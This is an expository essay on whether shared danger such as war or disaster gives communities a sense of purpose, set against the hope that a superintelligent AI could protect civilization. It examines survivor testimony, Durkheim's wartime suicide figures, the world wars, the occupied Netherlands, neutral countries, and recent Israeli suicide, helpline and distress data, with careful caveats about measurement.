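# Shared danger as a source of collective purpose, and what would be lost if a protector removed it

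## The claim that shared danger gives people purpose

People who have lived through wars and disasters often remember them as times when neighbours were closer and daily life mattered more than in peacetime. Sociologists have described this pattern for about a century, and suicide rates have fallen in many countries at war. Some writers conclude from such observations that danger shared by a whole community gives people a sense of purpose that is hard to find in safe societies.

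The conclusion matters to a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people hope that a superintelligent AI, a system that would far outperform humans at almost every mental task, could protect civilization from war, pandemics and other catastrophes. If danger is a source of purpose, such a protector would remove something people value along with the danger. Whether it would depends on exactly what danger contributes, which can't be determined from personal testimony.

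Adi Sarajlić presented programmes on Radio Zid during the siege of Sarajevo in the 1990s. In *Adi Sarajlić*, a May 2024 interview in FAMA Collection's oral history of the siege, he recalled a city without water, electricity, gas or food, where people looked for spiritual substitutes. He said those things are now abundant, but paying for them is a daily struggle and everything has lost its deeper meaning. He thought life was "much better during the war." He did not mention this deeper meaning in an August 1994 interview in the same archive, given while the siege was still going on. He described having to sprint across an intersection to get to work, and said that people had nothing to do and the radio helped them forget for a moment what was happening. He had once loved a film about an American disc jockey in Vietnam, but now thought it was a lie.

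Popular accounts tend to move quickly from such memories to an explanation. *The human concern for others would seem to be the one story*, in the Washington Independent Review of Books, pairs Bosnian journalist Nidzara Ahmetasevic's description of the siege as the happiest time of her life with the fall in European suicide rates during war, and credits a "sense of purpose" with giving depressed people hope.

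The American researcher Charles Fritz had studied the idea decades earlier. He opens *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), which he wrote in 1961, by asking why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions". Part of his answer is that the usual contrast between "normal" and "disaster" ignores the stresses of everyday life and the failure of modern societies to meet people's need for community, an objection he makes in a passage reproduced in Corvus Fugit's blog post *1961* (2019). If he was right, a disaster may help mainly by interrupting a bad routine. A protector who prevented disasters would then leave that routine in place, though people could try to improve it in other ways.

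### From danger to purpose, step by step

The claim is easier to test in pieces. Suppose a river threatens a town. The actual danger is the chance that it will flood, whatever the townspeople think. They watch the water and hear the forecasts, and the perceived danger is how likely and how bad they believe a flood would be. They also come to believe that whatever happens to their street will happen to them, which is called common fate. This belief may lead to a shared identity, in which a family begins to think of neighbours they barely knew as "us". Neighbours who see one another that way fill sandbags together, and the joint work may give them felt purpose, a sense that what they do matters.

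Any of these steps can fail. People in a town may not know they are in danger. Families with a second home on a hill may not share the fate of the rest. People who know they are all in the same trouble may still fight over the last boat, and people may spend a night filling sandbags without feeling any larger purpose.

The middle of the sequence has the best support. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, review research on survivors and conclude that shared identity connects common fate with mutual help. One study they cite surveyed a representative sample of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile. Exposure to the disaster predicted a sense of common fate, which predicted identification with other survivors. Identification predicted giving emotional support. It also indirectly predicted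 taking part in practical work for the community, through the expectation that others would help too. The researchers found no direct path from common fate to helping. Knowing that others faced the same trouble apparently led people to help only to the extent that they came to see those others as part of their own group.

That survey was conducted only once, after the event, so it cannot establish which step came first. Helping may have made people feel like a group. The survey also measured support rather than purpose. Evidence for the first and last steps of the sequence, from actual to perceived danger and from joint work to felt purpose, has to come from other sources.

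Where a protector would break the sequence depends on what people know. If engineers build a dam upstream of a town and announce it, the protection is known. The actual danger ends, and the perceived danger ends as soon as people believe the announcement. Nobody then has a reason to fill sandbags, and whatever purpose depended on the flood is lost. If the engineers tell no one, the protection is hidden. The townspeople are safe but believe they aren't, so they keep filling sandbags they no longer need. Their common fate, shared identity and nights on the riverbank can continue, at least until enough years have passed without a flood for people to relax. The physicist Max Tegmark has imagined a superintelligent AI that conceals itself in roughly this way.

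### Felt purpose and real contribution

Every Saturday a man carries groceries up four flights of stairs to a neighbour with a broken hip, and he feels that she depends on him. But her daughter has the same groceries delivered on Fridays, so the neighbour accepts his to spare his feelings and then gives them away. His felt purpose is high, but his real contribution, the difference he makes to whether she eats, is nil. He may still be giving her company. The reverse can also happen, as when a waterworks inspector prevents an outbreak of disease but finds the job pointless.

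The philosopher Harvey Lederman considers how much the difference matters through a related problem, the possibility that AI will do all the work anyone needs. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he argues that a discovery matters because of what it brings about. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved a great many lives. If it turned out that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, Lederman writes, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because Fleming's discovery was the one that relieved the suffering.

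Hidden protection is like a version of that example in which the alien had been secretly curing the infections all along, so Fleming's drug saved nobody, though he believed it had. On Lederman's reasoning, the discovery would then seem to lose most of its value, however Fleming felt about it.

Lederman would probably take a milder view of known protection. He holds that service, work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself. He accepts that its end would be a loss of some value, which people could reasonably grieve, but denies that it would be a loss on balance. He finds a strange narcissism in regretting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away the chance to be a hero. This is a strong reply to anyone who would keep a danger going for the sake of the helpers, since people who drown in a flood gain no purpose from it, but it is weaker against someone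 who is glad the danger has gone and wonders what will fill the time.

### Threat, disaster and response

"Danger" in these arguments can mean a future threat, a disaster that has already happened, or the work of responding to either. All three were present at once in Sarajevo, where shells might fall the next day, many people were already dead, and Sarajlić had a programme to present. His testimony therefore cannot show which of them gave the war its meaning.

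The US Office for Victims of Crime describes the warning period before a disaster, when there is only a threat, as a time of anxiety and wariness, with perhaps some excitement. Anxiety can draw people together. *Prosociality during COVID‐19* cites experiments by the psychologist Stanley Schachter, in which people whom he had made anxious together were more likely to seek out company. But wanting company is not the same as having a purpose. *Theorizing disaster communitas* (Matthewman and Uekusa, 2021) lists what the sociologist Peter Baehr thinks a threatened population needs to become a "community of fate". People must recognize a hazard that is close and common to them all. It must last, they must be unable to flee, and they must have the resources to do something about it. They also need dense contact with one another, a common language or some other connection, and rituals that set the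 period apart from normal life. Baehr writes that this kind of solidarity rests "not on love, but on danger, not on sympathy, but on fear".

Matthewman and Uekusa distinguish it from communitas, their word for the mutual help, equality and even joy that often appear after a disaster. But disasters do not reliably produce communitas. The 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, destroyed the ties of kinship and neighbourhood that had held the community together. *Disaster at Buffalo Creek. Loss of communality at Buffalo Creek* describes the survivors as apathetic people who "seemed to have forgotten how to care for one another".

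The work of responding may explain some of the difference. Matthewman and Uekusa say communitas emerges partly because official help fails to arrive where people need it, leaving them to act for themselves, and partly because acting gives them a sense of agency. If the work is what matters, another demanding project might do as well, as William James hoped when he looked for a peaceful substitute for war. Such a project will not be enough if people need fear to bring them together. Less might also be lost than this worry suggests, because people may draw together mainly after harm has struck, and most of the catastrophes from which a protector would guard civilization have not happened. Those threats may never have supplied much purpose.

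### What the measures can show

*Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* (Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 202,898 adults in 22 countries rated the statement "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10. National averages ranged from 8.87 in Indonesia to 5.67 in Japan, with the United States at 6.99 and the United Kingdom at 6.64. Padgett and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries, because translations, habits of answering and the season of the interviews all differ. The statement also doesn't quite measure felt purpose, since a person can understand her purpose and feel that she is failing at it.

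"Purpose" and "meaning" may not be the same thing. *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate* cites studies in which older Americans with more purpose were less likely to die in the following years, while a study of 1,361 older adults found no such relation for meaning. The distinction matters less for happiness. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a synthesis of earlier findings, reports broadly similar correlations for purpose and meaning.

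Researchers can rarely ask the same people such questions both before and during a war, so arguments about danger rely on substitutes. The closest are growth questionnaires, in which people report whether a traumatic event has changed them for the better, for instance in their relationships or values. The answers show perceived growth, or what people now believe about their own past, and Sarajlić's two interviews are a reason to be careful with such beliefs. To measure growth itself, researchers would have to test people before and after the event.

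Surveys of current symptoms of distress avoid some of the problems with memory. Bonanno, Brewin and colleagues (2010) reviewed such work and found that severe psychological problems after a disaster rarely affect more than 30% of the adults in a sample, and that often more than half have only passing distress. These findings give good reason to doubt that disasters do severe psychological harm to most people, but they provide little evidence about purpose. Someone who stays well through a flood may find life no more meaningful than before, while someone who has nightmares afterward may have a stronger sense of purpose.

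Helping behaviour is evidence of joint work. In *Survivors’ Solidarity and Attachment in the Immediate Aftermath of the Typhoon Haiyan*, Bartolucci and Magni (2017) studied 288 people affected by the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines and found that they took an active part in relief and gave strangers a good deal of help. People may help out of a feeling of purpose, but also out of habit or duty, or simply because someone is trapped and needs help. *More Than a COVID-19 Response* defines solidarity more narrowly than helping, as support people give others because they belong to the same community or group. An observer who sees only the help cannot tell whether it meets that definition, let alone what it meant to the helper.

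Suicide rates have been used in this debate longer than any other evidence. Émile Durkheim thought that suicide falls in great popular wars because they concentrate activity on a single end and integrate society more strongly, as Jones (1986) explains in *Suicide (1897)*. The rates often go back far enough to compare war with peace, and they do not depend on how survivors remember their feelings. But suicide is rare. The global rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). In a city of 100,000 with that rate, a fall of one third would mean about three fewer deaths a year. Everyone else's sense of purpose could rise or fall without changing the rate.

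The quality of suicide data also varies between countries. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that only 86 of the 183 countries with WHO estimates for 2021 had death records good enough to use directly. Officials often record suicides as accidents, homicides or deaths of undetermined intent, and war is likely to make deaths harder to classify. Even a perfect count would not show whether a fall in suicides came from people finding more meaning in life, finding work or spending less time alone.

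Comparisons between countries suggest a loose connection between meaning and suicide. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used Gallup polling from 132 nations and found that life satisfaction was higher in rich nations and meaning was higher in poor ones, partly because people in poor nations were more religious. The richer nations also had higher suicide rates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. This is what we would expect if meaning protected people from suicide, but religion might explain both the greater meaning and the lower suicide rates in poor nations. Happiness doesn't reliably predict suicide rates either. *Dark contrasts* (Daly, Oswald and colleagues, 2011) reported that the happiest places tend to have the highest suicide rates, but *Suicide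 in Happy Places*, a later analysis of US counties with more controls, found no significant relationship.

The connection between a population's sense of purpose and its suicide rate can be loose, as India and Australia show. In the survey that Padgett and colleagues describe, Indians rated their understanding of their purpose at 8.04 on average and Australians at 6.85. Yet the recorded suicide rates were similar, at 12.4 per 100,000 in India in 2022 and about 12 in Australia in 2021. The comparison is rough because the two countries compile their figures differently.

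## Suicide in wartime from Durkheim to the Second World War

When Émile Durkheim published *Suicide* in 1897, European governments had been counting suicides for only about seventy years, but others had already noticed that the counts dropped in wartime. The Italian physician Enrico Morselli reported the pattern in 1879 and attributed it to people's preoccupation with the fate of their country, as Oron (2012) recounts in *Wars and Suicides in Israel, 1948–2006*. Durkheim reused some of Morselli's data, added his own, and made the wartime drop part of a general theory of suicide.

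### Durkheim's figures and his explanation

Durkheim compared the number of suicides in a war year with the numbers before and after. His counts cover the wars of 1864 (German states against Denmark), 1866 (Italy and Prussia against Austria) and 1870–71 (German states against France).

| Country and war | Year before | Lowest war year | Year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony, 1864 | 643 | 545 | 619 | 15% |
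| Austria, 1866 | 1,464 | 1,265 | 1,407 | 14% |
| Italy, 1866 | 678 | 588 | 657 | 13% |
| Prussia, 1870–71 | 3,186 | 2,723 | 2,950 | 15% |
| Saxony, 1870–71 | 710 | 653 | 687 | 8% |
| France, 1870–71 | 5,114 | 4,157 | 5,275 | 19% |

A yearly count of 700 would seldom change by more than about 10 percent by chance alone, so most of these falls need another explanation, though Saxony's in 1870–71 may not.

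Durkheim argued that men's absence in the army, where officials found it hard to keep track of suicides, could not fully explain the wartime fall in suicides. Suicides among Prussian women also fell, from 616 in 1869 to 540 in 1871, and young men accounted for too few suicides to explain the drop. He estimated that a million Frenchmen in their late twenties would have accounted for about 100 suicides in six months of peace, but France had 957 fewer suicides in 1870 than in 1869.

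Durkheim also considered whether suicides only appeared to fall because officials had stopped keeping proper records. He argued against this because suicides fell among the victors as well as the defeated, and in some countries took several years to return to their earlier level. In France, the rate fell in the cities, from 202 per million in 1866–69 to 161 in 1870–72, but rose slightly in the countryside, where he thought suicides were harder to record. His argument is reasonable, but Paris was under siege for part of that period, and its clerks are unlikely to have worked normally.

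Durkheim thought popular wars reduce suicide because they integrate society more strongly. By integration he meant the strength of the ties that bind people to a group and its common life. He argued that suicide becomes rarer as these ties strengthen, whether the group is a church, a family or a nation, and he called suicide that results from weak ties "egoistic". His evidence, which Jones summarizes, included lower rates among Catholics than Protestants and among people in large families than in small ones. He thought members of a close group support one another and have something beyond themselves to live for, as members of a nation do for a while during a popular war.

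Durkheim's theory did not depend on danger. He found a similar drop in suicides around elections. French suicides in August 1889, at the start of a heated campaign, were 12 percent below those of August 1888. They stayed low in September and rose above the previous year's level again in October, after the voting. He wrote that the benefit came from the struggles a crisis brings on rather than from the crisis itself. If he was right, people in a country with no enemies could get some of the same benefit from politics, though two months around one election are weak evidence for that.

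The theory's weak point was its treatment of exceptions. Suicides in Prussia rose slightly in 1866, although Prussia was fighting in the same war as Austria and Italy. Durkheim argued that politicians had started that war and the Prussian public had cared little about it. Suicides in Bavaria rose from 425 in 1869 to 452 in 1870, which he attributed to Bavarians' lack of enthusiasm for joining the war against France. Both claims may be true, but he judged enthusiasm only by his own reading of history, so he could have explained almost any rise this way.

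### The two world wars

Louis Dublin and Bessie Bunzel found that suicide generally fell in the nine belligerents they studied from the First World War. Peter Sainsbury later found that it fell in 21 of the 22 countries he examined from the Second World War. Oron, using figures compiled by the psychologist David Lester, puts the average fall in the nations involved at 15.3 percent for 1915–18 and 13.5 percent for 1940–45.

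Those averages are close to the falls in suicide that Durkheim found for 1866, during a war that lasted a few weeks and never threatened most civilians. Durkheim had claimed that suicides fall more when a crisis is longer and more serious. The comparison is rough, since it sets yearly counts from a few countries against averages for many, but it doesn't suggest that more danger prevents more suicides. *Comparison of suicide rates in the USA and Australia* reports that rates in both countries reached low points during both wars, although neither mainland came under sustained attack.

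Researchers have several times tested the idea that suicide rates fell in wartime because soldiers were away, but it explains little of the fall. Pat O'Malley's 1975 study of Australia found a wartime fall among women. *Fewer Suicides*, a 1918 article in the British medical weekly *The Hospital*, reported that the rate among English men fell from 157 per million in 1901–10 to 151 in 1914 and 104 in 1915. The fall was largest among men between 45 and 65, very few of whom had gone abroad to fight.

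The Irish figures are hard to explain by national unity. *Effect of the First World War on suicide rates in Ireland* (Osman and Parnell, 2015) covers annual rates from 1864 to 1921. Suicide had been rising slowly for half a century and then dropped sharply from 1914. Men's odds of dying by suicide were about 19 percent lower in 1914–18 than the earlier pattern implied. Yet Ireland was bitterly divided in those years over its place in the United Kingdom, and an armed rising against British rule broke out in Dublin in 1916. Durkheim could have answered that political struggle also binds people to their own side. His theory would then survive, but the relevant group would be smaller than the nation, and a divided country could still have a low suicide rate.

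A fall in suicide during a war may also be part of an older trend. *Changes in Scottish suicide rates during the Second World War* (Henderson, Stark and colleagues, 2006) examined Scotland from 1931 to 1952, when the rate fell from 149 to 78 per million among men and from 58 to 35 among women. A lower rate in the war years would therefore have been expected even without the war. The odds of suicide fell by an estimated 3.4 percent a year over the whole period, but during the war they were about 8.5 percent higher than that trend implied. Among men aged 15 to 34 they were 18 percent higher.

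This result depends on the assumption that suicide would otherwise have declined steadily, which nobody can check. The rates for young men may also exaggerate the rise. Henderson and colleagues give 43 deaths and a rate of 199 per million for men aged 25 to 34 in 1943, which implies a population of about 216,000. Their figures for 1946, 23 deaths and a rate of 66 per million, imply about 348,000. Many men had gone to serve elsewhere during the war, and if the wartime population figure left out servicemen stationed in Scotland but the deaths included them, the wartime rate would be too high. Still, deaths nearly halved after the war while the number of men grew, so there probably was a real rise.

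Henderson and colleagues think that the strain of being a potential combatant contributed to the Scottish rise, and that older civilians may have felt the cohesion of wartime more than the young did. Durkheim also believed, as Jones explains, that a group can bind its members so tightly that they place little value on their own lives, and his main modern example was the army. His theory therefore allows the same war to lower suicide among civilians and raise it among soldiers. That may well be what happens, but it makes the theory hard to refute with national totals. The pattern also varied within Britain. The review *Suicides, suicide attempts and suicidal ideation among children and young people* cites both the Scottish rise and a study that found a fall in England and Wales.

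Misrecorded deaths are harder to rule out than missing men, and some people who would have died by suicide may have died in the war first. Neither is likely to explain a fall in suicide among middle-aged English civilians in 1915. Records for soldiers and for people in occupied or bombed cities often can't be checked against a second set.

### The occupied Netherlands

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940 and occupied it until May 1945. The Dutch suicide rate peaked in 1940 and again in 1945, when a simple reading of Durkheim would suggest low rates. To explain the peaks, the sociologists Frank van Tubergen and Wout Ultee used records of individual suicides from 1937 to 1948, because a national rate does not show who died.

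In the records, the 1940 peak is associated with suicides among Jews after the invasion. The occupiers had not yet imposed most of their anti-Jewish measures, and Dutch Jews still had the same families, friends and congregations as before the invasion, but the future they could expect had changed. The 1945 peak came around the liberation, when some Dutch people who had collaborated with the Germans, and could expect punishment and disgrace, killed themselves.

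Van Tubergen and Ultee concluded that suicide depends on people's expectations as well as their present ties. They argued that people become more likely to die by suicide when they expect their society to exclude them, and less likely when they expect it to include them. A war can lead some groups to expect inclusion and others to expect exclusion. Suppose a country's suicide rate is 10 per 100,000, both in the majority and in a persecuted minority that makes up 2 percent of the population. If the majority's rate falls to 9 and the minority's rises to 80, the national rate rises to 10.4, even though suicide has become rarer among 98 percent of the population.

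Later findings fit this account. *The Netherlands and World War II, Jews and suicide* (Ultee, Luijkx and van Tubergen, 2009) reported that the suicide rate among Jews was higher in 1942 than in 1940 and higher still in 1943. Regular deportations began in July 1942. Among non-Jews, suicide was less common in the middle years of the war than before or after it. Foreign Jews, many of whom had fled Germany and already knew what Nazi rule meant, were more likely than Dutch Jews to die by suicide.

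In Amsterdam, the odds of suicide in the first months after the invasion were about a third as high among Jews who belonged to a congregation as among other Jews. By 1942–43, during the deportations, there was no longer any clear difference. The early gap fits Durkheim's theory of religious integration, although a religious prohibition on suicide could also have produced it.

The Nazis confined the Jews of Lodz, in occupied Poland, to a ghetto. *Suicide in the Lodz Ghetto during World War Two* (2000) gives a suicide rate of 21.6 per 100,000 for 1941 and 84.6 for 1942. Few groups have shared a danger more completely, but people in the ghetto had almost none of the resources for action that Baehr's "community of fate" requires. Many may have helped one another a great deal, but a common fate does not keep suicide low when people can see no way to affect it.

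The two Dutch peaks may have a simpler explanation, which is that people killed themselves because they expected terrible suffering, whether or not they felt cast out. Jews had reason to expect much worse than exclusion, and collaborators may have feared prison or execution more than losing their place in society. Van Tubergen and Ultee inferred people's expectations from the group they belonged to and the date they died, which can't distinguish fear of exclusion from fear of pain and death. Their claim about inclusion has even weaker support, because the lower rate among non-Jews is consistent with a stronger sense of belonging but also with most of the other ways war changes daily life.

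### Countries that stayed out of the war

Sweden and Switzerland were neutral in the First World War, but their suicide rates still fell. Sweden's fell 29 percent, from 18.1 per 100,000 before the war to 12.9 during it, then rose to 14.5 afterward. Switzerland's fell 17 percent, from 24.0 to 19.9, then rose to 25.3. Both falls were larger than the average for the nations involved in the war.

Van Tubergen and Ultee's account can explain the low suicide rates in these neutral countries if people there also came to expect inclusion, perhaps because they feared their country would be next and drew together in readiness. This is possible, but the Dutch records provide no evidence for it. The low rates can't count as evidence either, because they are what the account is meant to explain. Testing the idea would require independent evidence that people in neutral countries felt more united.

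Swedish history points the other way. Sturfelt (2019), in *Wartime and Post-war Societies (Sweden)*, describes inflation, food shortages and severe inequality, which led to violent conflict and decades of polarization. Suicide among middle-aged men, at least, seems to have fallen toward the end of the war, when it should have risen again if Swedes had drawn together in 1914 and fallen out later. Death rates in Willner's *The Impact of Alcohol Consumption on Excess Male Mortality* show about 6 suicides a year per 10,000 Swedish men aged 40 to 59 in 1911–16, 4 in 1917–20 and 5 in the 1920s.

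Prosperity does not explain the timing of the Swedish decline in suicide much better. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online reports that Sweden's economy kept growing for the first two years of the war, then shrank by 6.1 percent in 1917 and 7.6 percent in 1918. Suicide was less common among middle-aged men in a period that began with those two years of recession.

Reduced drinking fits the evidence best. Swedes drank far less during the war, and consumption was lowest between 1917 and 1920. In Denmark, which was also neutral, higher prices and legal restrictions cut annual consumption from about ten litres of pure alcohol per adult to two in 1918. Willner finds that men's death rates then moved closer to women's in both Sweden and Copenhagen, and can think of no other factor that explains this as convincingly. Heavy drinking was mainly a male habit, and the suicide rate among Swedish women aged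 40 to 59 stayed at about 1 per 10,000 throughout, although a new sense of national unity should have reached them too.

This evidence is limited because Willner was studying deaths from all causes, and rounding the women's rate to 1 could hide a sizeable fall. Three periods are too few to establish that drinking and suicide moved together. But the alcohol explanation at least rests on a measured change, and nobody has yet measured a change in Swedish or Swiss solidarity.

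### Work and drink in countries at war

The Hospital had given the same explanation for England in 1918, along with another. It thought that less drinking and more employment were together enough to explain much of the fall in suicide. Wages had risen quickly, and the fall was greatest at about 45, the age at which men had begun to have serious trouble finding work before the war. The journal also gave some credit to the war's "enthralling interest", which is close to what later writers call a sense of purpose. It doubted that this had mattered much by the end of 1916, because the country had not yet taken the war very seriously.

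The English suicide rate for women was 47 per million in 1901–10, 45 in both 1914 and 1915, and 38 in 1916. So it didn't change in 1915, when the male rate dropped by almost a third. If a shared purpose had been the main reason for the male fall, we would expect some effect on women in the same year. Changes in drinking and employment could more easily have affected men first. The fall among women in 1916 is harder to explain in this way, since the male rate rose a little that year.

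Durkheim had dismissed alcohol as a cause of suicide because the regions where people drank most did not have the most suicides. That is a poor argument against an effect of wartime alcohol shortages, because regions also differ in religion, wealth and much else, any of which could mask the effect of drink. A sudden shortage, by contrast, changes drinking in one place within a year or two.

The most direct tests come from the United States. In *The Effects of War and Alcohol Consumption Patterns on Suicide*, Wasserman analyzed national data from 1910 to 1933, which covers the First World War and Prohibition. Suicide varied with alcohol consumption and the business cycle, but had no significant relation to American participation in the war. Monthly rates for 1910 to 1920 also show no significant relation to the war, and they suggest that the influenza epidemic, a shared danger that kept people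 apart, raised suicide.

For the Second World War, the main alternative to social integration as an explanation for lower suicide rates is employment. The sociologist James Marshall studied white American adults between 1933 and 1976 and argued in 1981 that suicide had fallen because unemployment had. *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?* quotes his conclusion that the trends do not show war directly lowering the rate. David Lester and Bijou Yang later gave this argument some support, according to Henderson and colleagues. Such an analysis compares war years with peacetime years in which about as many people had jobs. If suicide is no rarer in the war years, then war lowered the rate only by creating jobs.

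The war's apparent effect on suicide depends on the years chosen for comparison. Suicides peaked in 1932 in the United States and in 1930 in Australia, both during the Great Depression. A researcher who treats the 1930s as normal will find that the war lowered suicide, though much of the drop may have been recovery from the Depression.

However, jobs and purpose are not entirely separate explanations. A woman who has been out of work for three years and then finds a job in an aircraft factory in 1942 gains wages, company and a reason to think that her work matters to the war. An analysis that holds employment constant removes the effects of all three, so it may hide some of the effect of purpose that it was meant to test. We can also learn little about people under attack from the American evidence, because most Americans were thousands of miles from the fighting. It does show that suicide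 can fall in wartime for reasons that a country could reproduce in peacetime, such as full employment and less drinking. A protector who ended all wars would not have to take these away.

### What happened when the wars ended

The Hospital ended by warning that peace would bring unemployment and distress, and that the lower suicide rate might not last. Rates rose again in many countries. The Swiss rate ended slightly above its pre-war level, as the French count had in 1872, while Sweden's regained less than a third of what it had lost. Among Dutch non-Jews, suicide became more common again after 1945.

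The rise in suicides after a war is compatible with every explanation of the wartime fall. People lose a common cause when a war ends, but munitions factories also close and alcohol comes back into the shops. Durkheim thought integration could outlast the war that produced it, and he pointed to countries where suicides took years to return to their earlier level. In Austria, though, suicides had risen most of the way back by 1867, a year after its war.

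In other places suicide did not rise when peace came. Scottish rates kept falling, and by 1952 the rate among men was about half its 1931 level. *Suicides, suicide attempts and suicidal ideation among children and young people* reports that rates in Japan fell after the Second World War and rose only later, while rates in the United States held steady for a few years before rising sharply. The longer the delay, the less plausible it is that the end of the danger caused the rise. The same problem arises for Northern Ireland, where suicide rose after the 1998 peace agreement.

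Where suicide rates rose after the world wars, they mostly returned to near their prewar level, so peace ended a temporary reduction. For a protector who prevents wars from starting, the relevant comparison is with that prewar level, since people who never had the wartime reduction cannot lose it.

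## Suicide and distress in the recent wars in Israel, Gaza and Ukraine

Historians of the world wars have suicide counts but very few surveys of how people felt. In Israel and Ukraine, researchers surveyed the public before and during a war, and Israel has also published suicide counts for the war years. With both kinds of evidence, we can ask whether people feel better in a country where suicide has fallen.

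### Fewer suicides in Israel

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Rumours soon spread that suicides were rising. The Health Ministry and its National Suicide Prevention Council replied that there had been fewer from October to December than in the same months of recent years, as The Jerusalem Post reported. They offered two explanations: Israelis had drawn together in the emergency, and people in mental pain were focusing on an outside threat instead of their own troubles. The second does not require solidarity, since a threat can also distract someone who is alone.

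i24NEWS's *Ministry of Health presents expansion of mental health services* gives the ministry's later figures. They come from the National Institute of Forensic Medicine, which receives reports of about two thirds of Israeli suicides.

| Year | Suicides reported to the institute |
|---|---|
| 2017–19 (yearly average) | 293 |
| 2020 | 306 |
| 2021 | 278 |
| 2022 | 306 |
| 2023 | 284 |
| 2024 | 244 |
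| 2025 | 293 |

The 2024 count was 17 percent below the average for 2017–22. Chance alone would seldom move a yearly count of this size by more than about 12 percent, so something else probably contributed to the drop, but it may have been a change in reporting. If the institute had heard of 55 percent of suicides in 2024 instead of two thirds, its count would have dropped to about 244 even if just as many people had died.

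The number of suicides returned to 293 in 2025, although the fighting continued for much of that year. Israel's population had grown, so the rate was still lower than in 2017–19. The ministry attributes the wartime dip to resilience and cohesion at the start of the war. If that is right, the effect wore off while people were still in danger.

The ministry also reported 59 suicides from January to March 2026, down from 73 in the same months of 2025, and linked the fall to a new military operation, Lion's Roar. A difference of 14 deaths in one quarter could easily be due to chance.

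### What calls to a helpline can show

Suppose a helpline takes 100 calls a week, three of them about suicide. A war begins, and 50 worried parents call as well. The share of calls about suicide drops from 3 to 2 percent, even though the same three people call and are just as desperate.

A similar change occurred at ERAN, Israel's national emotional support line. *Suicidality Calls to a National Helpline after a Terror Attack and War* compares the three months before the attack with the three months after. Total calls rose from 67,555 to 89,445 while suicide-related calls fell from 1,887 to 1,663, so the suicide-related share dropped from 2.8 to 1.9 percent. About three quarters of that drop came from the increase in other calls. The researchers found no significant change in the daily number of suicide-related calls.

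A longer study gives better evidence of a real decline. Daniels, Zalsman and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidality calls to a national helpline*, analysed 615,046 calls made between October 2022 and early November 2024. Distress calls jumped after the attack. Suicide-related calls fell in number as well as share, and stayed lower for a year. Extra calls from anxious people would reduce the share of calls about suicide but not the number, unless suicidal callers found the line busy and gave up.

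Even a reliable number of helpline calls does not measure how many people are suicidal, because one person may call twenty times and many people who die by suicide never call. But the calls and the forensic count both fell during 2024, and an error in one would not cause an error in the other, so a temporary fall in suicide is fairly likely.

It is less clear that people drew together. Researchers studied 17,523 text chats at SAHAR, another Israeli support service, comparing October 2022 to May 2023 with the period from the attack to May 2024. The Jerusalem Post reported that the share about suicide fell from 17.8 to 12.9 percent, and the share about depression from 17.8 to 8.2 percent. Because more people were seeking help, these shares, like ERAN's, could fall even if the number of such chats rose. Chats about suicide would have increased if the total number of chats rose by more than 38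 percent.

The share about loneliness rose from 14.7 to 19.0 percent, especially among women and younger users. The researchers suggested that Israelis had pulled together and that this had protected some of them from suicidal thoughts. If everyone had pulled together, we would not expect loneliness to rise. Perhaps people with large families or active neighbourhoods became closer, while those without them felt more alone.

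### Distress rose while suicide fell

The best evidence of how Israelis felt comes from a representative sample of 710 people whom researchers happened to survey about six weeks before the October 7 attack and surveyed again about six weeks after it. *Israeli mental health in the aftermath of the October 7 terrorist attack* reports that the share with probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rose from 16.2 to 29.8 percent, probable anxiety disorder from 24.9 to 42.7 percent, and probable depression from 31.3 to 44.8 percent. "Probable" means that a person scored above a threshold on a questionnaire, which is not a diagnosis. The same people answered both times, so the comparison does not rely on memory.

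Bank of Israel's *The Mental Healthcare System* reports a similar change in the statistics bureau's yearly Social Survey. Of respondents surveyed in 2023 before the war, 25 percent had felt depressed at least sometimes in the past year, compared with 34 percent in 2024. The share reporting stress rose from 57 to 68 percent, and the share whose worries had disturbed their sleep rose from 41 to 51 percent.

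The Bank of Israel cites two studies in which symptoms of distress rose sharply in the first months of the war and then eased considerably. People closer to the fighting recovered more slowly. *Mental health distress and associated factors among online CBT service users* reports that in May 2024, 37 percent of residents in conflict-affected areas still had symptoms above the threshold for post-traumatic stress.

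Israel has roughly six million adults, so a rise of nine percentage points in reported depression means about half a million more people with reported depression. In the same year the forensic institute recorded about 50 fewer suicides than usual. Both can happen at once because suicide is rare. A war may give a few suicidal people company or distraction, or prompt their relatives to watch them more closely, while making many more people miserable.

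In Israel, suicide fell while many more people than usual were frightened, sleeping badly and depressed, so a fall in suicide doesn't show that war is good for morale. People may still have gained a sense of purpose, since none of these questions were about purpose.

### Suicide among Israeli soldiers

Suicides did not fall among serving soldiers as they did nationally. Ynet's *IDF reveals 2025 suicide figures for first time amid rising concern* (2025) reports that the army told a parliamentary committee of 14 suicides in 2022, 17 in 2023 and 21 in 2024. The army's casualty summary, IDF (2025), also lists 17 suspected cases for 2023.

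Federalna's *Haaretz* (2026), a Bosnian broadcaster's summary of reporting by that Israeli newspaper, adds that seven soldiers died by suicide in the twelve weeks of 2023 after 7 October, compared with ten in the previous nine months. The army had 22 suicides in 2025 and 23 in 2026 by late November, compared with an average of 12 a year in the decade before the war.

These are counts, and Israel called up large numbers of reservists in October 2023. If the army had doubled in size, 12 suicides a year would have become 24 without any change in a soldier's risk. In peacetime, some of the reservists who died would have been counted as civilians. So soldiers' risk of suicide may have risen less than the count did, and part of the civilian decrease may come from counting reservists as soldiers, though there were too few army suicides to explain the whole national fall in 2024.

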